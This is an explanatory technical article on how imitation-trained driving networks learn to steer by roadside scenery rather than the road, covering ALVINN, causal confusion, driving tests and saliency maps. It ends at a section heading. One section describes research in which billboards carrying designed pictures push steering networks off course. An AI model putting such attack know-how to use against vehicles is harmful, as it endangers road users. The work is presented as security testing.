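# Reliance on scene background in driving networks trained to imitate human steering

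## How a network that copies human steering learns to use the background

A driving network is a neural network that turns camera or other sensor images directly into steering or a short planned path. Engineers usually train one by imitation learning, in which they record what a human driver did in many situations and adjust the network until its output matches. In these recordings, the grass verges, trees and walls along the road often correlate with the correct steering angle, so the network can learn to steer by them. It then fails where the scenery changes, even if the road is just as easy to follow.

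A well-known early case dates from 1991. Dean Pomerleau, then a graduate student in robotics at Carnegie Mellon University, was teaching a neural network called ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) to steer a military Humvee. On each trip he drove for a few minutes while the network learned from his steering, and then let it drive. One day the vehicle came up to a bridge and suddenly swerved to one side, and Pomerleau avoided a crash only by grabbing the wheel. Back in the lab he tested the network's responses to many different images and found that it had been using the grassy roadsides as its guide to the direction of the road. At the bridge there was no grass. This is a recollection, which Pomerleau gave twenty-five years later, in 2016, for Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*

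*Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, Pomerleau's 1992 doctoral thesis, describes a network trained on a two-mile stretch of four-lane divided highway. It drove for about four miles until it reached a bridge with concrete barriers along the edge, where it swerved so sharply that the safety driver had to step in. A magazine account that the thesis otherwise supports speaks of city streets rather than a highway. On the training stretch, the only thing on the left side of the image was grass, which appeared as a dark triangle in the upper left corner. The further left the vehicle was, the larger the triangle grew and the more the vehicle needed to turn right, so the triangle's size was almost enough to determine the steering direction. The network's weights were consistent with reliance on this triangle, as they were large for the upper corners of the image and small for the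 centre and bottom.

On 32 test images with a guardrail in place of the grass, Pomerleau found that the average steering error was more than twice the average over the full test set of 180 images. The four-mile drive succeeded partly by luck, because that stretch had no guardrails and little traffic. When other cars passed, the vehicle often swerved slightly towards or away from them, depending on how bright they were against their surroundings.

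### Learning from pairs of images and steering angles

The training data for such a network are pairs: a camera image, and the steering angle that the human driver held at that moment. The network itself is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in the brightness values of the image and puts out a steering angle. A second formula, the loss, measures how far that angle lies from the human's. The usual choice is the mean squared error,

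L = (1/N) Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where N is the number of recorded images, ŷᵢ is the network's angle for image i and yᵢ is the human's. A procedure called back-propagation works out how a small change in each weight would change the loss. The training program then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this until the loss stops falling.

The version of ALVINN that Pomerleau described in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* was a tiny network. It shrank each video image to 30 by 32 pixels and passed it through five intermediate units to 30 output units, which represented steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. It learned in about five minutes while a person drove at walking pace or slightly faster.

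The chip maker NVIDIA revived the idea on a larger scale with a convolutional network. The first layers of such a network slide small filters across the image, and each filter computes the same weighted sum at every position. One filter may come to respond to a slanting edge wherever it appears, and later layers combine such responses into larger patterns. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, used five convolutional layers and three ordinary ones, with about 250,000 weights in all, and had collected some 72 hours of driving. The steering angle was the only training signal, because the engineers wanted to avoid listing by hand the features that a car should recognise. Nobody labelled the road, the lane or the verge in the images, so the data contain no direct record of what the driver was responding to.

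Driving networks from 2025 and 2026 take more inputs and produce more outputs than earlier ones. In the system described in *Drive-JEPA* (2026), the network receives images from several cameras around the car, the car's speed and acceleration, and a route command, and it returns a series of future positions and headings. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trace this move from steering angles to planned paths in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, and they judge that reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and reward, has been less dominant than imitation. The training target has changed less. According to *CausalDrive* (2026), recent systems generally still learn to reproduce the expert's complete recorded path.

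### Why a low loss does not separate a cause from its companion

The loss depends only on the network's outputs for the recorded images. A network that uses the road edge and one that uses the grass have the same loss if they give the same steering angles on those images. But if the grass is easier to detect, the network that uses it has the lower loss, and training moves towards that network.

Where grass appears in the image is correlated with which way the driver must turn because both depend on the vehicle's position on the road. This correlation is spurious. Neither variable causes the other, so the correlation holds in the training data but breaks elsewhere. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, gives the example of airline tickets. Holidays raise both prices and sales, so an algorithm trained on the sales records may learn that higher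 prices sell more tickets.

A small calculation shows how far the preference for the cleaner cue can go. Let y be the correct steering, scaled so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. The network has two cues. It sees the road edge with some noise, r = y + n, where n is independent of y and has variance 0.25; shadows, worn paint or a coarse image could all add such noise. It sees the grass line cleanly, g = y. Suppose that the output is a weighted sum, a·r + b·g. The error is then

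y − a(y + n) − b·y = (1 − a − b)·y − a·n,

and its average square is

(1 − a − b)² + 0.25a².

Neither term can be negative, and both are zero only when a = 0 and b = 1, so least squares puts weight 0 on the road edge and weight 1 on the grass. The best network that used only the road edge would have a weight of 0.8 and an average squared error of 0.2, so it would look clearly worse on the training road.

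If the car needs a correction of 10 degrees where there is no grass, then g = 0 and the network outputs 0 × r + 1 × 0 = 0 degrees. The road edge is still in view and its reading, r, is still about 10 degrees, but its weight is 0. The inferior network that used only the road would have turned by 8 degrees on average. A real bridge can also do more harm than a missing cue. ALVINN's camera showed bright concrete where its training images had shown only dark grass, which is probably why the vehicle swerved instead of just failing to correct.

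Pomerleau doubted in his thesis that recording more driving, with some bridges in it, would be enough. Over many miles of highway the grass predicts the steering well, so the network can lower its total error by using the grass everywhere, even if this causes large errors on the few images without it. The same happens in the two-cue example. If a share p of the training images has no grass (g = 0), least squares gives the road edge a weight of p/(p + 0.25) and the grass the rest.

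| Training images without grass | Weight on road edge | Weight on grass | Average output where the grass is missing and 10 degrees is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 degrees |
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.4 degrees |
| 10% | 0.29 | 0.71 | 2.9 degrees |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.33 | 6.7 degrees |

One bridge image in a hundred barely changes the weights. The table overstates the problem for a real network, because a weighted sum must treat every image alike, whereas a network with several layers could learn to steer by the road edge whenever the grass is missing. But it can learn that rule only from images without grass, and while those are rare, learning it barely lowers the average loss. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) describes a general form of this trade-off, in which a network that minimises average error may give up accuracy in rare, hard situations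 to copy the common, easy ones more exactly, and more data can then make it generalise worse. Rare events remain a structural limit of imitation learning for driving, according to *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026).

The network also does not go on to learn the road edge as a backup. Under a squared loss, the update to each weight is proportional to the remaining error, so once the grass has brought the error close to zero, the weight on the road barely grows. In *FeatureBoost*, O'Sullivan, Langford and colleagues made this observation about learning algorithms in general, calling them "lazy" because they extract only the minimum information needed to fit the training set. Their main example is a steering network that learns the edges of the road and ignores the painted stripes, so it has no other cue to use in a tunnel, on a bridge or beside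 a passing truck.

That example motivates their paper but is not one of its experiments, which used medical, voting and artificial data. It also overgeneralizes about ALVINN, which they say typically did not learn centre lines. Pomerleau found that on a lined two-lane highway the network did form detectors for the yellow centre line and the white line at the right edge, while on single-lane roads it formed detectors for road edges and road-shaped regions. It learned to detect whatever accompanied correct steering on the road it was trained on. The example is still useful because the cue that disappears in it is the road edge, which most people would consider a good cue for steering. It shows that a network that depends on one good cue can fail in the same way as one that depends on grass.

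### What counts as background

A task-relevant cue is a part of the scene that determines correct steering wherever the car is used, such as the road edge, a lane marking or another vehicle. The background is everything else in the image, including things that correlated with correct steering in the training data. Background reliance is how much the network's steering changes when only the background changes. The same strip of grass can be a task-relevant cue or part of the background, depending on where the car is used.

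*Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) is NVIDIA's own account of its network, by then named PilotNet. The researchers looked for the image regions that most influenced the steering, and found that these included grass at the edge of a road and bushes along the roadside. Although this kind of cue had sent ALVINN off course at the bridge, they counted its use as a success, arguing that a human driver would use the same cues and that engineers would have had trouble thinking of them in advance.

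Steering by the grass beside a road can be useful or risky, depending on the road. On an unmarked lane between fields, the road ends where the grass begins, so a driver needs to pay attention to the grass. PilotNet's designers had good reason to be pleased that their network did so on roads like this. But on a highway bridge the grass stops and the road continues, and an image of the network using the grass on an unmarked lane doesn't show what it will do there.

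In a more extreme case from Pomerleau's thesis, the road was so poorly defined that the network had nothing consistent to follow, but a railway line ran beside it. Pomerleau turned the camera towards the track and, in about four minutes, trained the network to keep the rails at a fixed place in the image. The rails determined the correct steering along that stretch, but anywhere else the same network would be steering by background scenery.

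Snow caused a subtler failure. A network trained on a paved path without snow could not drive there once snow lay on the ground, and a network trained with snow could not drive without it. In the processed image, the path was brighter than its surroundings without snow and darker with it. The path's border still determined the correct steering direction, so the network had relied on the right part of the image but on the wrong property of it. A diagnosis therefore needs to identify that property as well as the region the network uses.

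Someone assessing a driving network should begin by writing down where the car will run. A cue is background if it can change somewhere on those roads while the correct steering stays the same. A grass verge is a usable cue if it borders the road along the whole route, but it is background if the route crosses even one bridge, because the verge stops there and the correct steering doesn't change.

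### Causal confusion, and two faults that resemble background reliance

Background reliance is one form of a wider problem called causal confusion, in which an imitating network relies on something that correlates with the expert's action but does not cause it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard illustration. Two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. The first sees the windshield and the dashboard, including a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The second sees the same images with the dashboard masked out. The first network learns to brake when the light is on, which copies the recordings almost perfectly but fails on the road, because the light comes on only after somebody has braked. The second network drives well despite having less information, because it has to watch for pedestrians.

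Some of what the network sees causes the driver's action, and the rest is made up of nuisance variables. To keep working when conditions change, the network must depend only on the causes. We can distinguish the two by asking what the driver would do if somebody changed one variable by hand. If somebody switched on the brake light artificially, the driver would carry on as before, and if somebody replaced the grass with concrete, the driver would stay in lane. Recordings of ordinary driving generally cannot settle such questions, because nobody has changed one variable while leaving the others alone. Testing the network on more recordings from the same roads does not help either, because the nuisance variables still appear alongside the causes and the network still scores well.

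The brake light is an effect of the driver's action, while the grass and the action share a cause. This difference helps distinguish background reliance from a closely related fault, in which a network copies its own past motion. People steer and brake smoothly, so what the driver did a moment ago predicts well what the driver does now. If the input reveals the car's recent movement, the network can learn to continue it.

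De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and others in the realistic streets of the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A network given the car's past positions matched unseen recordings of the expert better than a network without them, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 against 0.989. But when driving, it needed 2.94 interventions on average against 1.30, and had 6.49 collisions against 3.38. Results varied widely between runs, especially for collisions, but the network with past positions did worse on every driving measure.

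A network can also steer badly because it copies its past motion, and changing the scenery would not fix that fault. ALVINN and NVIDIA's 2016 network had little chance to copy past motion because each worked from a single image at a time. A present-day network that receives its own speed and acceleration can do so, and engineers need to check for both faults before attributing a bad steering decision to the background.

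Drift into situations the human never visited can also look like reliance on the background. A good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain almost no images from a car halfway onto the shoulder. When the network makes a small error, its next image is slightly unfamiliar, its next output is slightly worse, and the errors build up until the car leaves the road. Both Pomerleau and the NVIDIA engineers foresaw this and added artificially shifted images with corrected steering. Without these images, even a network that used only the road edge could drift, because it would never have learned how to steer when the edge appears at an odd angle.

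Background reliance can appear even when the vehicle has not drifted. Pomerleau's guardrail images came from a drive in which a person steered and kept the vehicle properly in its lane, yet the new scenery alone more than doubled the network's error.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how separate sensitivity to a shift in conditions is from causal confusion. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists them as two weaknesses of imitation learning. De Haan and colleagues argue that a shift in conditions often does harm through causal confusion, because once the network drives, its own actions break correlations that held while the human drove, as with the brake light. Their argument is weaker for roadside scenery. A verge runs along the road however well the car is driven, so the correlation breaks only where the verge ends or changes. A network that steers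 by grass can therefore correct its own errors and hold its lane for miles, as ALVINN did for four, while the safety driver sees no sign that it depends on the grass.

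## Driving tests that show whether the background matters

A driving test reveals background reliance only if the scenery changes while the road stays easy to follow. The easiest test compares the network's steering with recordings of human driving on new roads. Letting the network drive on new roads is harder because it requires a simulator or a car with a safety driver. Driving the same road at night or in another season can mean waiting months for the right conditions. Changing only the roadside is the most laborious test on a real road, but it is the only one in which a failure can be attributed directly to the background.

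### Recordings from unseen routes

An open-loop test runs the network on recorded images and compares its outputs with the human driver's actions, without letting the network drive. It takes little time and puts nobody at risk. The recordings should come from roads outside the training data, because on the training roads the grass in the background still predicts the steering.

A large error on these recordings shows that the network learned something that does not carry over to the new roads. The background may not be the cause, since the new roads may also have sharper bends or a different surface. Sorting the images by scenery helps separate these explanations. If the error is much larger on images with guardrails than on the rest, as it was in Pomerleau's thesis, the roadside is the most likely cause.

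A small error proves much less, partly because an average can hide rare failures. Suppose that one network is always 1 degree off, sometimes to the left and sometimes to the right. Another is exact on 99 images out of 100 and 10 degrees off on the last, where the grass stops. Their mean squared errors are equal:

1² = 1 and (99 × 0² + 1 × 10²) / 100 = 1.

The network with the small, steady error would wobble within its lane, while the other would swerve at every bridge. Measured by mean absolute error, the swerving network would even look ten times better, with an error of 0.1 degrees compared with 1 degree.

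The recordings also contain only images taken while a human drove. A mistake by the network does not change the next image, so the test cannot show whether the network would recover from it.

*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) tested how well open-loop error predicts driving. The researchers trained 45 steering networks in CARLA, a driving simulator with traffic, pedestrians and adjustable weather. The networks differed in training data, depth and training details. Each attempted 25 trips in a town and weather that were new to it. Among the better half of the networks, squared steering error had a correlation of only 0.39 (in absolute value) with the share of trips completed, so it accounted for about 15% of the variation in that share (0.39² ≈ 0.15).

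Two networks had the same squared error, 0.0066, on recordings from the new town, but one completed 4% of its trips there and the other 56%. In a closer comparison of another pair with similar errors, one network completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. The network that crashed made a large but brief error in a turn, which hardly affected its average error.

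Better recordings and measures raised the correlation to 0.61 with absolute error, and to 0.77 with squared error on images from three cameras, two of which were turned 30 degrees, one to each side. The side cameras show the road roughly as it looks when the car has veered off course, so their images can be used to test whether the network can recover. But any grass by the road still appears in these images, so a network that depends on grass could still score well.

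For systems that plan a path, the usual open-loop error, which is the distance between the planned and recorded positions, is no more reliable. In *DriveE2E* (2025), a comparison of five systems, the one with the lowest open-loop error was not the best driver, although the one with the highest error was the worst. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for seven systems and found a rank correlation of −0.36 between this error and the driving score in simulation. The correlation should be negative, since less error should mean better driving, but with seven systems one this weak could easily be chance. They also cite an earlier result that matters more for background reliance. A simple network that received only the car's speed and acceleration, and no images, matched the best open-loop scores on a widely used dataset,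 so a good score doesn't show that a network uses the right part of the image.

Open-loop scoring has improved since then. The NAVSIM benchmark checks whether a four-second plan made from recorded images would lead to a collision, take the car out of the drivable area or make too little progress. Across eight systems, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between NAVSIM scores and driving scores in simulation. Some systems still ranked differently on the two, including a very cautious one that came third on NAVSIM but fifth in simulation, because the simulator penalised it for driving too slowly.

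The gap between results on recordings and results in simulators remains wide on individual manoeuvres. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested leading driving models on 269 turns at junctions, using three photorealistic simulators that rebuild scenes from real drives. Four of the models planned successfully for 86% to 95% of the turns in NAVSIM's recordings. When the same models drove, they passed between 9% and 68% of the turns, depending on the model and the simulator, even though the rule for passing was more lenient. Guan and colleagues recommend reporting at least one test on real recordings and one in which the surroundings react to the car, because the two kinds of test support different claims.

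### Letting the network drive on unseen routes

In a closed-loop test, the network drives, so its outputs determine what it sees next and small errors can add up. A failure on an unseen route shows that the network cannot drive that route reliably, which open-loop error cannot show. The failure alone does not identify the cause, which may be the scenery, the shape of the road, the traffic or the network's own drift.

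CARLA's second town has different streets, buildings and shadow patterns from the first. Codevilla and colleagues found in 2018 that a network trained without regularisation (measures that discourage memorising) completed 92% of its trips in the training town but only 8% in the new town and weather. A network trained with strong regularisation and randomly altered images did nearly as well in the training town, at 88%, and much better in the new town and weather, at 36%.

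In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, Santana and colleagues (2019) reported a much smaller drop in success rate for a deeper network that also learned to predict the car's speed. On empty streets, its success rate fell from 97% to 90% in the new town and weather, while an older network's fell from 79% to 24%. In dense traffic, the newer network succeeded in only 42% of attempts in the training town and 24% in the new one. Traffic can cause failures of its own, so a test of the roadside's effect should begin without it.

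Their networks also had an "inertia problem", in which the car stopped and did not start again. In the training data a stationary car usually stays stationary, so the networks had learned to link low speed with not accelerating. This is causal confusion, but it does not involve the background. The share of trips that failed this way grew with the amount of training data, and in most conditions the best results came from 10 hours of driving rather than 100. Because problems like this can also raise the count of failed trips, a tester should record how each trip ended.

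Chance differences in the car's position matter too. Gao and colleagues had models drive each turn in one simulator from eight slightly different starts. Most models passed from some starts and failed from others on 23% to 41% of the turns, even though the scenery was the same. Rotating the car by 4 degrees at the entry to the junction made models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they had otherwise passed. A single failed turn beside an unfamiliar building therefore does not show that the building caused the failure.

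In some simulator tests, other software also corrects the network's output. According to *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), this happens in Bench2Drive, a common set of 220 CARLA routes, where the controller steers towards the next target point and overrides the model's output. A network could respond badly to the scenery and still complete the route, so the tester needs a log of both the network's output and the command that reached the wheels.

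Success on an unseen route shows only that nothing on that route made the network fail. If the new road has grass on both sides, a network that steers by grass will pass. To reveal this reliance, the test route has to include places where the usual scenery stops, such as bridges, tunnels, walls and building sites.

### The Tartu drives on a new track, at night and in snow

The most detailed comparison on a real car is *LiDAR-as-Camera for End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Aidla and colleagues, 2022), from the University of Tartu in Estonia. The team recorded more than 500 km of human driving on rally roads, mostly narrow gravel roads with very little traffic, between May and October 2021. They trained one group of networks on images from a front camera and another on images from a LiDAR, a sensor that sends out laser pulses and measures what returns. Each LiDAR image combines distance, the strength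 of the reflected laser light and the surrounding infrared light. Both groups used a slightly modified version of NVIDIA's PilotNet and took images of the same size, with everything above the horizon cropped out.

The networks drove a 4.3 km test track in both directions. They controlled only the steering, and the car's speed at each point was 80% of what a human had driven there. A safety driver took the wheel whenever the situation looked too dangerous. The researchers counted these takeovers, except those at junctions and for oncoming cars, which the networks had not learned to handle. They trained three copies of each main network on the same data.

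| Condition | Camera: metres per takeover | LiDAR: metres per takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Test track absent from the training data | 4,232; 2,091; 1,199 | 4,221; 4,233; 2,811 |
| Test track included in the training data | 2,830 | No takeover in 8,437 m |
| Night, test track absent from the training data | Left the road at once | 1,027 and 2,792 (one copy, two drives) |
| Night, test track included in the training data | None reported | 8,522 |
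| Snow, test track absent from the training data | Left the road at once | 425; 364; 226 |

When the researchers added one human drive in each direction on the test track to the training data, the LiDAR network needed no takeovers, while the camera network drove about as well as those that had not trained on the track. The evidence that the LiDAR network had memorised the track is thin, because one of the LiDAR copies that had never trained on it needed two takeovers on one day and none on the next. Even these copies were not wholly independent of the track, because the researchers used recordings from it to decide when to stop training.

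The LiDAR networks still drove well at night, as expected, because LiDAR supplies most of its own light. They did much worse in snow, where the three copies needed 75 takeovers in about 24 km, compared with 7 in about 25 km in autumn. The camera networks could not drive at all at night or in snow.

During the November and winter tests, a missing software setting swapped the red and blue channels of the camera images. The researchers discarded the November daylight results and retested the camera networks in May 2022, but they never repeated the night and snow tests with correct colours. They doubt that correct colours would have helped much. In November daylight, the same networks had driven between 665 and 1,186 m per takeover with the colours swapped, so the swap alone does not explain why they left the road immediately at night and in snow. It may still have made those conditions harder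 to handle.

The valid daylight results also come from different months, November for the LiDAR and May for the camera, so small differences between the columns mean little. A direct comparison in May was impossible because the LiDAR had by then been moved from the centre of the roof to the front. Moving it cut the three copies' distance per takeover to between 252 and 481 m, about as bad as in snow.

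Even without these flaws, the winter test could not isolate the effect of the background, because snow covers the road as well as the roadside. In the LiDAR's reflected-light images, the road looked very different in winter while the vegetation looked surprisingly similar, which counts against blaming the roadside alone.

In snow, the LiDAR networks drove reasonably well in the forest and along a section lined with bushes, but failed on sections between open fields. They may have used trees and bushes to find the road once its surface looked unfamiliar, or open fields may give any driver fewer clues to where a snow-covered road ends. A network trained only on the distance images needed a takeover about every 76 m in ordinary autumn weather and struggled even in the forest, so the shape of the trees was not enough by itself. Separating the two explanations would require clearing the road but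 leaving the snow on the verges, or removing the bushes but leaving the road as it was.

The researchers also used the drives to check open-loop error on a real car. Across 17 test drives, the correlation between mean absolute steering error and distance per takeover was −0.76, considerably stronger than in the 2018 simulator study. However, eight of the drives had swapped colours or a moved LiDAR, so much of the correlation may come from the difference between faulty and working inputs. They had also matched each drive with recordings from the same track in a similar season. Steering error on summer recordings would not have predicted how the networks drove in snow.

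### Changing only the roadside

If only the roadside changes while the road, traffic and light stay the same, a large change in steering proves that the network responds to the roadside. The network may also use the road edge. A small change in steering shows only that this alteration had little effect.

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) applied this logic to a wider range of changes. It used 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA, and the two routes in each pair had the same place and traffic but differed in one feature. Seven recent driving models lost 22.8% of their success rate on average when the feature changed. This figure does not measure background reliance, because most of the pairs tested how the models reacted to unfamiliar obstacles, animals or blocked roads.

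One group of pairs comes closer to a roadside test by adding things that should not affect the driving, such as a crowd standing on the pavement or a building site in the next lane. These additions reduced performance less than any other kind of change, and most models kept high scores. But a model can react to an addition and still score high. Two models drove about 10% slower on average, and one of them swerved around a building site that was not in its way.

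Removing a familiar cue did more harm than adding an irrelevant object. In CARLA's building-site scenario, the site blocks the car's lane, so the car must change lanes. When the researchers removed the main warning sign but left the obstruction, the score of a model with a camera and LiDAR fell from 33 to 0 out of 100. Another model, which receives the exact positions of objects instead of images, fell from 100 to 0 when they removed the traffic cones and left the sign. The obstruction was the reason to change lanes, but these models had learned to react to what usually stood beside it, much as ALVINN had learned to steer by grass. Better vision alone would not fix this fault, since it also appeared in the model that doesn't use images.

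The clearest evidence from real roads that a roadside object can change the steering comes from billboards. In *DeepBillboard*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) placed a 6-by-4-foot board beside a straight campus road and covered it with pictures designed to mislead a particular steering network. They recorded video from a car that a person drove past the board at 20 miles per hour, then ran the network on the video. With a plain white board, the network steered almost straight ahead. With the misleading pictures, its steering was off by 4.86 to 26.44 degrees on average, depending on the picture and the light. One picture turned the steering to the left and another to the right.

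The researchers treated an error of more than 19.8 degrees as dangerous, and the network's error exceeded that in 268 of 900 video frames. By their calculation, such an error would take the car a metre off course in a third of a second. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes that a change in steering angle instantly points the whole car in the new direction. The test did not use a self-driving car, so it also could not show whether the network would have corrected its steering as the car moved.

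In *PhysGAN* (2019), a later study of three steering networks, the misleading pictures looked like ordinary advertisements. The largest steering errors on the road were about 14 to 18 degrees with these pictures, and about 1 to 2.5 degrees with the ordinary advertisement on the same board or with random visual noise. To imitate a self-driving car, a person drove very slowly and steered by hand according to the network's calculated errors. The car reached the kerb after ten seconds with the misleading sign, but stayed on the road with an ordinary sign.

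These experiments measure the worst effect a roadside sign can have, and everyday reliance on the background may be much smaller. The same networks barely reacted to normal advertisements and would have passed a test that used only those. The results also don't show whether the networks rely on grass, since a network could ignore every billboard and still depend on the grass beside the road. A network needs to be tested with both ordinary scenery, to measure how reliable it is, and designed pictures, to measure how easily somebody could attack it.

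An attacker would therefore not need to touch the car or the road. Zhou and colleagues point out that anyone can rent a billboard, and that few rules govern what it shows. A misleading picture could affect every passing car that runs the same network, while a human passenger might see only an advertisement. In both studies, the researchers had full access to the network when they designed the pictures, so an attacker without a copy of it would have a harder task. They also tested only small steering networks, and the errors may differ in size in the larger planning systems of 2026.

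### A minimal test protocol

The test needs a stretch of road where the tester can change the roadside without changing the correct steering. A straight section and a gentle bend, both bordered by grass, would be enough to start with. On a closed track, the tester could hide the grass behind temporary barriers or sheets that stand well clear of the road edge. A simulator can replace the grass with concrete, and editing recorded images is even cheaper. The new roadside should resemble something the car will meet in use, such as a bridge wall or guardrail.

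Everything else stays fixed: the network's weights, the road surface, the light, the traffic, the speed, the starting positions and the software that turns the network's output into steering. The camera's position needs special care. When the Tartu researchers moved the image crop sideways by a single pixel, the car's position on the road changed visibly. If the camera mount is bumped between two drives, the effect could therefore be mistaken for background reliance.

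A person should first drive the section with the original roadside, drive it again with nothing changed, and then drive it with the new roadside. The tester runs the network on all three recordings and compares its steering at matching points along the road. If s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the steering angles in these three drives, the quantities to compare are

repeat difference = average of |s₂ − s₁|,

roadside difference = average of |s₃ − s₁|.

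The repeat difference is how much the steering varies when the scenery stays the same. Only the part of the roadside difference above that level is evidence of background reliance. The tester should also report the largest difference that lasts about half a second, since the average can hide a brief swerve where the grass stops.

If the difference is small enough for the network to drive safely, the next step is closed-loop drives that alternate between the original and the changed roadside, so that a slow change in the light affects both equally. Gao and colleagues' eight starting positions are a sensible model for tests in a simulator. It also helps to shift the lane markings or the road edge in a separate drive while leaving the verge alone. A network that responds to neither change may be copying its past motion, in which case its lack of response to the roadside does not show that it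 steers by the road.

Someone deciding whether to use a particular network should test that exact copy many times, because another trained copy may behave differently, while someone comparing two training methods needs several copies of each. In 2019, Codevilla and colleagues trained the same network 12 times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training images. They estimated that the success rate could vary by as much as 42% in dense traffic and 23% on empty streets. The figure for empty streets fell to 4% when the networks started from weights already trained on a large collection of photographs. Three copies, as in Tartu, are a reasonable minimum for tests on a real road, where each drive is expensive. In a simulator, a dozen is practical and gives a much better idea of how much results vary between copies.

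Takeover counts can differ by chance. If two sets of drives cover the same distance with a and b takeovers, a rough rule is to take the difference seriously only when it exceeds 2√(a + b). The best and worst camera copies in Tartu needed 2 and 7 takeovers on the unseen track. Their difference of 5 is below the threshold of 2√9 = 6, so the drives do not show that one copy was better. The LiDAR networks' 7 takeovers in autumn and 75 in snow differ by 68, far above the threshold of about 18. The rule assumes that takeovers are independent. If one awkward bend causes a takeover on every lap, the tester should count that bend once and test on more road.

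## Computing a saliency map for a driving network

Once a test has shown that the roadside changes the steering, a saliency map can help identify which part of the image is responsible. It scores each region of the image by its estimated influence on the network's output, and engineers usually display the scores as bright patches over the camera image. Computing the map requires only recorded images and a copy of the network, so an engineer can also make one before any road test to decide which part of the roadside to change.

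A pixel's "influence" can mean how much the steering would change if the pixel became slightly brighter, how much of the current steering angle the pixel accounts for, or how strongly the network's filters respond to it. Each method below measures one of these, so two methods can produce different maps for the same image without either being wrong.

### Weights and sensitivity in ALVINN

Pomerleau spent a chapter of his 1992 thesis working out what ALVINN had learned. Each of its intermediate units had one weight for every pixel, so he could print the weights as a picture. In a network trained on roads of one width, one unit had positive weights in a road-shaped area on the left of the image and positive weights to the outputs for a sharp left turn, so it steered the vehicle back towards a road that appeared on the left. In a network trained on roads of varying width, one unit detected only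 the road's left edge.

Many units were harder to interpret, so Pomerleau added a second method, which he called sensitivity analysis. He showed the network images with the road at many positions and angles. For each image, he took a unit's activation, h, and the weight, w, from that unit to the output for the correct steering direction, and calculated

contribution = h × w.

In one network with four intermediate units, only two helped to turn on the correct output. The other two mostly worked against it. When he repeated the calculation for a wrong output, 15 places away from the correct one, he found that these two units were suppressing wrong answers.

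The method also showed that a network trained on a road without left turns strongly suppressed the correct output whenever the road required a left turn, although pictures of its weights looked ordinary. Pomerleau varied only the road, so his results do not measure the effect of grass. The same calculation would work if the position of the grass line varied instead.

His pictures of the weights have no direct equivalent for a convolutional network, because a filter's weights describe a small pattern rather than a place on the road. Later methods therefore calculate a separate map for each image.

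### Gradients of the steering angle

The most direct method asks how much the steering angle, ŷ, would change if pixel i became slightly brighter. If xᵢ is the pixel's brightness, its score is

Sᵢ = |∂ŷ/∂xᵢ|.

Training uses back-propagation to find the effect of each weight, and the same method can find the effect of each pixel. It takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. For the simple network that outputs 0 × r + 1 × g, where r is the road edge and g is the grass line, the gradient is 0 for the road edge and 1 for the grass line, which correctly shows that the output depends only on the grass line.

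In a network with several layers, the gradient can miss a cue that the steering depends on. Suppose that g now measures how clearly the grass stands out, and that the network steers by 10 × min(g, 1) degrees. At g = 2 the output is 10 degrees, and making the grass slightly fainter would not change it, so the gradient is 0. But if the grass disappeared, the output would fall to 0 degrees. The gradient describes only the effect of small changes, so the engineer can't use it to predict how the network will steer on a bridge, where there is no grass.

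Integrated gradients address this by following the image all the way from a neutral starting picture, x′, which is often plain black. The method mixes the two pictures in steps, calculates the gradient at each step, and averages:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂ŷ(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

Here α runs from 0 (the starting picture) to 1 (the real image). In the example, g rises from 0 to 2. The gradient is 10 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half, so its average is 5, and the score is 2 × 5 = 10 degrees, which is the full effect of removing the grass. In general, the scores of all pixels add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the two pictures.

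The method needs dozens of passes through the network for each image, and its result depends on the starting picture. If that picture is black, any black pixel in the image scores exactly 0, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0. The grass that misled ALVINN appeared as a dark triangle, so a black starting picture could have hidden it. An engineer looking for background reliance should repeat the calculation with a second starting picture, such as a uniform grey or a heavily blurred copy of the image.

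Grad-CAM is a coarser method that uses feature maps, which record how strongly each filter in a convolutional layer responded at each position. It multiplies each feature map by the average gradient of the output with respect to that map, adds the results, and sets negative values to 0. If positive outputs mean steering left, this last step removes everything that pushes the steering to the right, so a steering network needs a second map with the sign reversed.

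All of these methods need the network's output to be a single number. For a recent network that plans a path, the engineer has to choose one, such as the car's planned sideways position two seconds ahead. In 2020, Tampuu and colleagues knew of no notable use of gradient methods in end-to-end driving, although these methods were popular in other fields and required a manageable amount of computation.

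### VisualBackProp, step by step

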